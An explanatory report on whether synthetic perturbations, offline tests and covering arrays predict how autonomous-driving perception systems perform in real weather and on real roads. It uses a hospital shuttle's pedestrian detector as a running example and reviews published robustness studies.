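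This method can repair a domain definition that lists the right parameters but sets their ranges without accounting for how the parameters depend on each other. It can't show that the detector works in the repaired domain. If the shuttle has driven in a certain combination of rain and fog and someone has classed the record as inside, that point extends the domain even if the detector missed every pedestrian. One record counts as much as a thousand near-identical ones, because the method merges them and ignores their number when it draws the boundary.

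People still have to choose which parameters to record. If the logs contain the time and the shuttle's position and heading, engineers can calculate the angle between the camera and the sun and add it to the domain. If the detector's failures depend on something that nobody recorded, such as how glossy the road is, this method has no coordinate for it.

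## Do artificial perturbations predict performance in real conditions?

The shuttle's maker would like to conclude that if its detector copes with simulated fog at 200 m visibility, it will also cope with real fog at 200 m. The strongest form of this inference is that scores are about the same in both, so a recall of 0.85 in simulated fog means about 0.85 in real fog. A weaker form is that rankings are the same, so the better of two detectors in simulated fog is also the better one in real fog. Developers often rely on a third form, that training on simulated fog helps in real fog.

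Tests with artificial perturbations can rank detectors correctly without accurately predicting their performance in real conditions. Suppose three detectors have recalls of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 in simulated fog, and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in real fog. The ranking is the same and the correlation is 1, but each simulated recall is 0.30 too high.

Real fog has effects that the fog equation leaves out. It wets the road, which then reflects headlights, and leaves drops on the lens. It also softens shadows, as Mohamed and Huang note. People put up their hoods or stay at home. The effects also persist; for example, a drop on the lens can hide the same part of the view for minutes. Several bad conditions often occur at once.

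### The dispute over image classifiers

Most of the early evidence concerns ImageNet classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 of them under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. Others used unaltered photographs from a different source, including ImageNetV2, for which researchers collected new pictures by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

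Ordinary models all did worse on the new pictures, and their accuracy on the old ones predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore gave a model credit only for what it achieved beyond this trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy expected from the old pictures

Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy on the old pictures typically reach 64% on the new ones. A model that scores 76% on the old pictures and 66% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. If a model does better on the new pictures only by as much as its higher accuracy on the old ones predicts, its effective robustness is zero.

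By this measure, robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For small adversarial changes, it was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but even then the best model only cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

This is weaker evidence against simulated fog than it may seem, because none of the natural test sets was a collection of bad weather. It isn't surprising that training on noise helps little with new photographs of ordinary objects. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions, and say a particular corruption may still predict a particular natural change. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated better than most corruptions with the new photo collections, although models trained on them gained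 no substantial effective robustness there.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared results on them with results on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. The training methods they tried included AugMix, which blends several simply altered copies of each training image, and DeepAugment, which passes images through neural networks with deliberately damaged internals.

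| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The rankings on synthetic and real blur nearly agree. Better ordinary accuracy can't explain the improvement, since the model in the last row made slightly more errors on clean ImageNet photographs than the one in the first (24.2% against 23.9%). But training with both methods removed 20 points of error on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur. The two sets contain different photographs, so their error rates aren't strictly comparable, but a developer relying on the synthetic result would have expected too large an improvement in practice.

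The same methods barely helped with other natural changes. A shopfront classifier trained on pictures from North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. AugMix, the most successful method in that test, lowered the error rate in France to 55.4%.

### Similarity as an explanation

Why did training on one set of distortions help with some changes and not with others? Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that it depends on how closely the training distortions resemble the ones in the test. They measured resemblance with a neural network's internal description of images:

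distance = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

Here *f(a)* is the average change that a training distortion *a* makes to this description, and *f(c)* is the same average for a test corruption *c*. The minimum is over a large sample of training distortions, so one close match is enough. In one experiment, models trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur continued to perform well on impulse noise until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

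Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of simple training distortions on small images. For 12 of 15 corruption types, the distance between the training distortions and the test corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the model's error on that corruption. They then built a new test set from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary model.

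| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (combinations of simple edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. DeepAugment with AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, presumably because its distortions are more varied. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on training with artificial distortions showed no consistent loss, so the new set is not simply harder.

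Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity also explains the conflict between the two earlier papers, though they tested no real corruptions. This is plausible, since synthetic blur resembles real blur but noise does not resemble a French shopfront. The two groups also disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues too found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave substantial effective robustness, 11.2 points, on the other paper's collection of paintings, cartoons and toys.

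### Simulated and recorded weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied this question for driving in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The researchers tested each model on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's corruptions applied at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of driving images taken in real fog, rain, snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models.

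| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Average of all 15 types | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

ImageNet-C's frost corruption, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost, predicted performance in real fog better than its fog corruption did, probably because the fog corruption does not vary with distance. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test distance-based fog, so their low figure for fog is not evidence against it. The low figure for night is even less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

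The overall correlation does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that photographing such conditions is unnecessary. They compared raw scores, without subtracting the score expected from each model's performance in clear weather. A newer model that is better at everything will score well on both real and synthetic snow, and this alone can produce a high correlation.

The evidence on training is less encouraging. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on clear road images and others on the same images with distance-based fog. They tested all of them in simulated fog and then on 1,140 photographs of real fog. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1:

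| Training images | Simulated fog, 150 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

The benefit of training on simulated fog disappeared in real fog. However, all the scores in the last column are so low that fog can hardly be the main cause. The real photographs came from another region and dataset, and a detector trained on part of that dataset reached 0.255 on the rest. The experiment therefore shows that simulated fog didn't make up for a change of place and camera. It provides little evidence on whether adding simulated fog to the hospital's own images would help the shuttle there.

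Training detectors on simulated fog and then on real fog gave mixed results. With the usual learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model, the detectors were slightly worse than one trained without the simulated fog. With ten times that rate they were slightly better, at 0.257 to 0.267. Mohamed and Huang compared the rates on the test images, so part of this small gain may come from a lucky choice of rate. *CNS-Bench* (2025) is more positive, reporting that a classifier trained further on a half-synthetic mixture improved on a set of real, shifted images.

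How realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to whether to trust it. In 440 comparisons, people judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older simulation 93% of the time, yet detectors first trained on the older fog did just as well in real fog. The synthetic snow with the correlation of 0.867 doesn't look much like real snow either. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, matches its synthetic rain and snow to real photographs on two image statistics each, but notes that this matching does not test whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

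In tests on recorded weather, the weather is rarely the only thing that changes. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on ACDC. Performance fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest fall at night. But the clear images came from a different collection, so the fall also reflects different streets and a different camera. The finding that performance fell most for buses is also based on few examples, since the fog images contain only 23 buses.

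Artificial weather avoids this confusion. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares the same computer-generated scenes in clear and bad weather, and finds that snow raised the share of drones that detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. Only the weather differed, so it explains the increases, but this comparison does not show whether real snow and fog have the same effect.

The best design records the same place in both clear and bad weather. According to *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026), ACDC includes a matching view in normal conditions for its bad-weather images, and another collection, CATS-V2V, records ten drives at each of ten locations. The shuttle's maker could do the same with mannequins along the route. Suppose recall is 0.98 on a clear morning and 0.75 on a morning with a measured visibility of 240 m, and adding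 simulated fog of 240 m to the clear images gives 0.85. The simulation then reproduces 0.13 of the 0.23 loss in recall. The remaining 0.10 measures the effect of everything the simulation leaves out, and the maker would have to set the domain's visibility limit higher than the simulated results suggest.

Comparisons between artificial perturbations and real conditions are rare because real data is scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, has 101 images.

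### Large pretrained models

Newer vision models often build on CLIP, which was trained to match images from the web with their captions. Methods that make such models more robust to synthetic corruptions now tend to help on natural collections too. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains a small model to imitate CLIP. It outperforms an earlier method on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C and, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, on natural variants of ImageNet. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts CLIP while it is in use and outperforms the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four collections, including ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches.

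These gains are small differences in plain accuracy, so some may only reflect models that are better overall. It is also hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web, which is why Li and colleagues built LAION-C. Hendrycks and colleagues saw an early case of this problem. Training on a billion Instagram pictures cut a model's error on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram is full of such pictures. ImageNet's collectors had excluded them, and training on a larger version of ImageNet barely helped.

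None of these results compares simulated with recorded fog, so they provide little evidence on whether performance in simulated weather predicts performance in real weather. A detector trained on thousands of real foggy photographs may well still suit the shuttle better than one trained on none.

### Perturbing and retraining driver assistance

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, used the PerturbationDrive library to apply 32 perturbations from the literature. They tested a segmentation model on computer-generated street scenes and a network that controls a car's steering and speed in two simulators. For each perturbation, the network drove ten roads at each of five strengths, or 50 drives in each simulator. The segmentation score below is the average intersection over union.

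| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending of two image regions | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | Not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
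| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Every category of perturbation exposed some failures, but not every perturbation did. Zigzag lines, for example, never stopped a drive, though they made the steering less steady. The most harmful perturbations differed between the two simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to how each one models the car's movement. Snow stopped 70% of drives in one simulator and 4% in the other. We can't assume that a result that varies this much between simulators will hold on a real road.

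They then trained both systems further on perturbed images and tested them in the simulators' own weather, the driving network only in Udacity and on a new set of 15 roads:

| Simulated conditions | Segmentation score before | After | Drives completed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
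| Snow | Not tested | Not tested | 35% | 78% |

Retraining helped in other conditions, but the perturbations may not account for all of the improvement. The extra training also introduced new scenes and roads, which probably explains why results improved in ordinary conditions too. A comparison with retraining on the same amount of extra unperturbed data would have separated the two effects. Still, the gains were much larger in fog and rain than in ordinary conditions, so the perturbations very likely contributed.

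The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% of drives succeeding under a dark, overcast sky, is probably a misprint. The same table lists seven failures in that condition before retraining, so about half of the drives on the 15 roads would have succeeded. Retraining also made the car weave more in most conditions.

The perturbations included simple versions of fog and snow, so the weather in the second test was not entirely new to the systems. That weather was also simulated, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to real roads.

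### Training on the test

The shuttle's engineers know that fog will come, so they should train the detector on fog. Testing it in fog on new scenes still fairly measures how it handles that kind of fog, but no longer indicates how it would react to something unforeseen, such as steam from the laundry. Similarly, a good score on a whole suite of perturbations suggests that a model can cope with disturbances it has never met, but once the model has been trained on that suite, the score mostly shows that it has learned those particular perturbations.

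Researchers usually try to prevent this by removing the exact test corruptions from the training data, but Mintun and colleagues show that removing them isn't enough. In a small experiment, they trained models on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. These models did much better on motion blur, although no training image had motion blur, because the overlaid images look similar to blurred ones. Since a rare match is enough to improve performance, a few similar images in a large training set can make the test unreliable.

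As a remedy, Mintun and colleagues propose dividing the perturbations the way developers already divide images, with one set for training, a second for choosing between models, and a third for the final test. They would make the groups of perturbations as unlike each other as possible. The engineers might train on fog, rain and noise, choose between versions of the detector using blur and glare, and save steam and smears on the lens for the final test.

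Testing on held-out perturbations makes the results somewhat more informative, but they depend on which perturbations the testers hold out. On the set of ten dissimilar corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had lower errors than ordinary training. Without two of the ten, their errors would have been 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

Real recordings are also needed, because they don't share the simulator's errors. Their training and test data need the same separation. One foggy morning produces thousands of nearly identical frames, and if some go into training and others into the test, the detector can score well by memorizing that morning. Mohamed and Huang therefore kept all the frames of a scene on the same side of the split. For the shuttle, it would be safer to separate whole days. Recordings can also contain disturbances that nobody thought to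 simulate, but only those that occurred while the camera was running.

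## Do failures of the model predict failures of the whole system?

Failures of the model only partly predict failures of the whole system. A model-level test, also called offline or open-loop, runs the model on recorded data. In a closed-loop or online test, the model's outputs drive the machine, which changes what its sensors record next. The shuttle's fog results so far are all model-level. They measure the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, but the hospital wants to know whether the shuttle will hit anyone.

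### How errors add up or cancel

Suppose a network steers a car from camera images, and an error turns the front wheels 1 degree too far left in every frame. With 2.8 m between the axles, the car is about 1.2 m off course after 20 m. If the error instead alternates between 1 degree left and 1 degree right, at ten frames per second and 20 km/h, the car drifts by about 3 cm over the same distance. The average size of the error is 1 degree in both cases, so an offline test that reports only this average gives both cases the same score.

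The car's new position also changes the next image, which gives the network a chance to correct itself. Suppose it steers back by 2 degrees for every metre that the car is off course. The constant error of 1 degree then moves the car only as far as the point where the two balance:

offset = steering error / correction per metre = 1 / 2 = 0.5 m

If fog hides the edge of the road and the correction drops to 0.5 degrees per metre, the 1-degree error makes the car settle 2 m off course, probably outside its lane. An offline test can measure the error but hardly ever the correction, because a human driver kept the car near the middle of the lane in nearly all the recorded images.

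The timing of a detector's errors matters. Suppose the shuttle approaches a pedestrian from 60 m away at 20 km/h. Its camera takes about 108 frames on the way, and a recall of 90% means the detector misses her in about 11. If the misses are scattered, software that tracks objects between frames can estimate her position in the missed frames. If all 11 come in a row just as she steps off the kerb 15 m ahead, the shuttle travels 6 m before it reacts. It then has less than 9 m left and needs 10.5 m to stop. Misplacing her by 20 cm in every frame, however, would do no harm if the planner keeps a metre of clearance.

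Offline scores can also be too strict. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did, such as passing a parked van at a greater distance.

### A dispute over steering networks

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. A network failed offline if its average steering error was at least 2.5 degrees. It failed online if the simulated car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane. Adding up their results for the three networks gives this table:

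| | Passed online | Failed online |
|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline | 2 | 74 |

An offline failure was a reliable warning, since 74 of 76 led to a failure on the simulated road. Online failure was only slightly less common after an offline pass, at 77% of the 194 passes compared with 83% of all drives. In one scenario that passed offline but failed online, the error stayed below 1 degree in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. An earlier paper by the same team, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found the same pattern with two networks and 50 scenarios, and attributed it to small errors that accumulate.

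Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which offline testing would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) attributed much of the disagreement between model-level and system-level tests to averaging. If a network's steering error is 0.5 degrees for 57 seconds and 10 degrees for the last three seconds before the car leaves the road, the average is just under 1 degree, and the network passes. They measured the error only in the three seconds before a failure. They also objected to using reference steering angles from an autopilot that had followed a different path, so they took the correct angle from the most similar labelled image instead.

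With these changes, offline and online results agreed in 94% and 100% of cases for two networks in a simulator, and in 83% and 86% on a small physical car. In the simulator, averaging over the whole drive missed 20 of 36 failures, while the three-second window missed two.

This explains the failures better than it predicts them, because a tester has to know when the car failed before measuring the last three seconds before the failure. The comparison was also easy, because all the failed drives had corrupted images and all the safe ones had clean images. Any measure that reacts to corruption would have separated them. Testers need to separate harmful corruptions from harmless ones, and this experiment included no harmless ones.

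### Seventy-two perturbations and a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (July 2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, took the question to a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The street is 450 m long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the right-hand side. They tested two systems:

- A small neural network with eight main layers turns camera images directly into steering commands. The team trained it on 150 drives along the same street.
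- A LiDAR system removes the ground from each scan, groups nearby points into objects, and passes these to a planner that steers around them. The grouping is geometric, so no part of this detector learns from data.

The 41 camera perturbations come from PerturbationDrive and have five levels each. The 31 LiDAR perturbations have three.

| Stage | What the team did | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Perturbed a 128-second recording and compared the outputs with the original ones | 298 |
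| The car's computers | Replayed recorded data on the car's hardware and timed the perturbations | 298 |
| Driving | Perturbed live sensor data while the car drove | 119 |
| Retraining | Drove the original and a retrained steering network in natural conditions | 30 |

Only the last two rows involve driving. The paper sometimes gives the number of camera perturbations as 42, but its results list 41, and only 41 fits the total of 298 (41 × 5 + 31 × 3).

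The second stage removed perturbations that were too slow to use on a moving car. The software had 33 milliseconds for each camera image and 200 milliseconds for each LiDAR scan. Five camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations exceeded these limits, including a LiDAR snow simulation that took 36 seconds per scan. The camera fog took 288 milliseconds per image, so the car never drove in it. The camera rain was also too slow.

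To simulate weather in LiDAR data, the team wrote faster approximations that randomly delete points, more often at greater distances, and add false returns near the car. Their fast fog model left 77% of detections intact on average, while two slower fog models left 88% and 95%. The collisions under the fast model therefore don't show that the car would also have crashed under the slower ones.

### Two offline scores

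For the camera, the main offline score is the mean squared difference between the steering commands for the perturbed and the original images:

steering error = average of (command on perturbed image − command on original image)²

The unit appears to be radians of steering-wheel angle, because the paper equates 3.14 with half a turn of the wheel. If so, an error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical difference of 18 degrees at the steering wheel, and an error of 0.80 to 51 degrees. The largest difference in any single image exceeded a sixth of a turn for 40 of the 41 perturbations.

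For LiDAR, the main score is retention, and another score measures how far the surviving boxes move. Retention and steering error both measure stability rather than correctness.

On the street, the car drove at 20 km/h. The team began with the strongest level and moved to weaker ones only after a failure. A run failed if the steering swung too wildly for the car to start, or if the car turned too little or too much in a bend, left the road, or hit something such as a parked car.

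### Where the scores and the street disagreed

| Perturbation | Average offline result | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: simulated raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at the highest level |
| Camera: equalised brightness levels | Steering error 0.65 | Finished, with the most restless steering of all |
| Camera: JPEG compression | Steering error 0.35 | Turned too sharply at the three highest levels |
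| Camera: pixelation | Steering error 0.10 | Turned too sharply at the highest level, after 72% of the route |
| Camera: high-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges and fine detail | Steering error 0.10 | Collided at the highest level, after 96% of the route |
| LiDAR: random thinning of points | 74% of detections kept | No failure |
| LiDAR: another method of thinning | 97% kept | Collided at two of three levels |
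| LiDAR: uniform noise on objects | 97% kept | Collided at all three levels |
| LiDAR: fast rain | 91% kept | Failed at all three levels |

These are the most striking cases, and the full results give more support to offline testing of the camera system. The car drove with 36 of the camera perturbations. Of the 18 with the larger average steering errors offline, 13 caused at least one failure. Only two of the other 18 did, pixelation and the high-pass filter. A tester who drove first with the perturbations that had the larger offline errors would have found most of the perturbations that caused failures, but one who skipped the other 18 would have missed a collision.

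The same division is much less useful for LiDAR. Of the 20 perturbations the team drove with, nine of the ten with the lowest retention caused a failure, but so did seven of the ten with the highest.

Lambertenghi and colleagues calculate rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the settings identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with failure on the street was 0.56 for steering error and 0.40 for lost detections. They also report that none of the five worst camera settings offline was among the five worst on the street. We can conclude little from this, because the car failed at 36 camera settings in their results, and most of them must tie for the worst failure rate.

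There was about one street run per setting, so luck may have decided some of the outcomes. One run nearly succeeded, ending in a collision after 96% of the route. In the later retraining experiment, the original network failed twice and finished once on the same wet road.

The paper names three LiDAR perturbations that had comparatively strong offline effects but caused no failure. Its results support this for only one of them, random thinning. The other two, which cut out parts of the scan, left 94% and 97% of detections intact, so it is unsurprising that they caused no failure. The text and the results also seem to number the LiDAR levels in opposite directions. This makes it unclear which failures happened at the weakest level, except for the six perturbations that caused a failure at all three levels.

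The car crashed even though the LiDAR system kept nearly all its detections. In the runs that succeeded, it still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m. The team saw detections disappear briefly and reappear in successive frames, and suggests that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. The share of detections kept also doesn't account for false ones. All six noise perturbations that the team tested on the street, which add or displace points, caused failures. Some of that noise may have created false obstacles, and a planner can hit a real car when it swerves to avoid them.

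The experiment covers one car, one street and one speed, and neither system resembles the shuttle's. One is a learned steering network with no planner to smooth its errors, and the other is a LiDAR system that has a planner but whose detector isn't learned. The experiment therefore doesn't test how errors pass from a learned detector through a planner, which is what the shuttle's engineers need to know.

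### Retraining for mud, raindrops and glare

The team then retrained the steering network on its original images plus one perturbed copy of each, with a randomly chosen perturbation and level. They drove the full street three times in each condition with each network, this time without artificial perturbations:

| Condition | Original network, runs finished | Retrained network, runs finished |
|---|---|---|
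| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The difference is large in the four difficult conditions, with 12 of 12 runs against one of 12. This is the best evidence so far that training on artificial perturbations can help under real ones. The paper announces a test under heavy cloud but reports no result for it, and the 30 runs it counts are exactly those in the table.

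The perturbed copies showed no new roads, so new scenery can't explain the gain. The team didn't retrain a third network on unaltered copies, so longer training might explain a little of it. In ordinary conditions, the retrained network also stayed slightly closer to the reference path.

The perturbations included simulated raindrops, glare and splatter, so the real versions weren't entirely new to the retrained network. Both networks had also learned to drive on the street used for the tests, though in autumn rather than winter. The retrained network might do much worse in the rain somewhere else.

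The raindrop results also suggest that artificial tests can miss real failures. The original network finished its route with simulated raindrops at the highest level, then failed all three runs with real ones. The simulated test used a shorter stretch of the street, so the comparison isn't exact, but an engineer relying on that test would have expected no trouble with raindrops.

### Simulators and physical cars

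A closed-loop test in a simulator includes the feedback that recorded data lack, but the simulator introduces errors. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), by the same three researchers who re-examined the offline tests, compares a simulated car with a physical one at one-sixteenth scale. Three steering networks drove both cars around copies of the same 11 m track with 19 image corruptions at five levels, giving 285 pairs of runs.

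The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. Severity depends partly on where on the track the car failed, so in some of the mismatched pairs both cars failed. But the physical car also failed in 25 of the 86 settings in which the simulated car finished without leaving the track.

Without corruptions, the distributions of steering commands in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed. Someone who compared only the model's outputs would have concluded that the simulator was faithful. The researchers suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response contributed to the difference.

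In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried to separate these causes with a similar small car. They compared full simulation, a physical car that receives simulated images, a physical car that receives real images with virtual objects added, and fully real driving. Differences in the images changed the car's behaviour more than differences in its movement. Adding virtual objects to real images came closest to real driving. For the shuttle, this favours inserting a virtual pedestrian into live camera images over building the whole hospital in a simulator.

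### Which uses of model-level tests survive?

Offline tests are safest to use for finding faults. In the experiments, steering networks with large offline errors usually drove badly too. If the shuttle's detector misses six out of ten pedestrians in simulated fog, the engineers should investigate before anybody drives the shuttle in fog. Sometimes a large offline error doesn't lead to bad driving, as with the simulated raindrops. Investigating it then creates some unnecessary work but puts nobody at risk.

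Offline tests can also help compare versions if the score measures something relevant to driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems that plan a car's path. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path did not significantly predict how well seven of these systems drove in a simulator (rank correlation −0.36). A score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in the simulator across eight systems.

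Even this score ranked some systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive came third offline but fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because the version of the driving score they used counts slow driving separately. They also cite research from Waymo in which offline error tracked closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across different designs. An offline comparison of two versions of the shuttle's detector is therefore more reliable than a comparison with another company's detector. None of these results involves perturbed inputs, so they don't establish whether the rankings hold in fog.

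Simulated tests can also help to decide which physical tests to run. *Mind the Gap!* took the 86 settings that the simulated car had completed and selected the 42 where the network had been least certain of its steering. Driving only these on the physical car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. The paper describes the four missed failures as "just 5%" of runs, but they are 16% of all the failures.

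An offline test can't replace driving, but recorded data are more useful for testing the shuttle than a steering network, because the shuttle follows a fixed route and its detector affects only when it brakes. Until the software would brake differently than in the recorded drive, the shuttle would be in the same position and receive the same images. The engineers can run foggy recordings through the detector, the tracking software and the braking rule together, and measure how far from each pedestrian the shuttle would start to brake. If the shuttle needs 10.5 m to stop and would start braking at 8 m, the test has found a collision that might not show up in the detector's recall.

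Once the brakes come on, the recording no longer matches what the camera would see. The real shuttle would slow down and its nose would dip, tilting the camera. The detector might then stop detecting the pedestrian, and the software might release the brakes. To find out, the engineers have to drive the shuttle towards a mannequin, with the fog added to the live images.

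## How much can a finite set of tests show about the whole domain?

A drive towards a mannequin in fog tests one combination of conditions, and the shuttle's domain contains far too many combinations to test each one this way. Suppose the engineers describe the detector's domain with ten parameters, such as visibility, rain and the height of the sun, and pick five values for each. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years.

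Pairs of values are much easier to cover. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in all. Each test sets a value for every parameter, so it covers 45 of these combinations. The engineers therefore need at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough.

### Covering all pairs

Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array. Here is a small one, for three parameters with two values each:

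| Test | Light | Visibility | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | 2 km | None |
| 2 | Bright | 200 m | Light |
| 3 | Gloomy | 2 km | Light |
| 4 | Gloomy | 200 m | None |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so four tests cover every pair. Testing every combination of all three conditions would take eight, and none of the four tests has gloom, fog and rain together.

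EASA requires a performance evaluation to cover all pairs of domain parameters under LM-16 and IMP-12, the objectives for confirming that verification is complete. The Concept Paper doesn't specify how many values each parameter needs, so one applicant could divide visibility into two ranges and another into fifty.

Covering arrays rest on the assumption that most failures need only a few conditions at once, as Arif and colleagues explain. But a detector with enough margin for any two conditions can still fail when three occur together. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's contrast is 25 times the camera's noise and the detector needs a ratio of 5. If fog, gloom and vibration each halve the ratio, one condition leaves 12.5 and two leave 6.25, so the detector passes every pair. With all three, the ratio falls to 3.1 and the detector misses her.

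The ten parameters have 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations of three values. Each test covers 120 of them, so a suite of 40 tests covers at most 4,800, or 32%. Covering a pair of values also gives little evidence of how well the detector performs on it. If recall is 0.40 in gloom and fog, and the suite has one pedestrian in those conditions, the detector has a 40% chance of passing.

The coverage that "all pairs" guarantees depends on how the testers define the parameters. *M³-Test* (2026), which perturbs both the image and the wording of questions put to vision-language models, gives an example. Suppose there are ten types of change at five levels each for images, and the same for text. If testers treat "image change" and "text change" as two parameters with 50 values each, covering all pairs takes 2,500 tests. If they treat type and level as separate parameters, the minimum drops to 100. Both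 suites cover all pairs, but the smaller one omits most of the 2,500 combinations of image change and text change. *M³-Test* therefore judges a suite by the failures it exposes on questions the model answers correctly without perturbation, not by input coverage alone.

Arif and colleagues try to predict the results for combinations of perturbations that have not been tested. Three perturbations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations, of which one has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. Their tool, TestifAI, runs the tests with one or two perturbations and estimates the rest. If the perturbations act independently, it can multiply their individual scores. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an estimate of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together.

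This multiplication counts ordinary errors more than once. If a model is right on 80% of clean images and two perturbations have no effect, the product is 0.64, but the true score is still 0.80. The paper also assumes that three perturbations are probably independent if every pair is independent, and this assumption fails in the example with fog, gloom and vibration.

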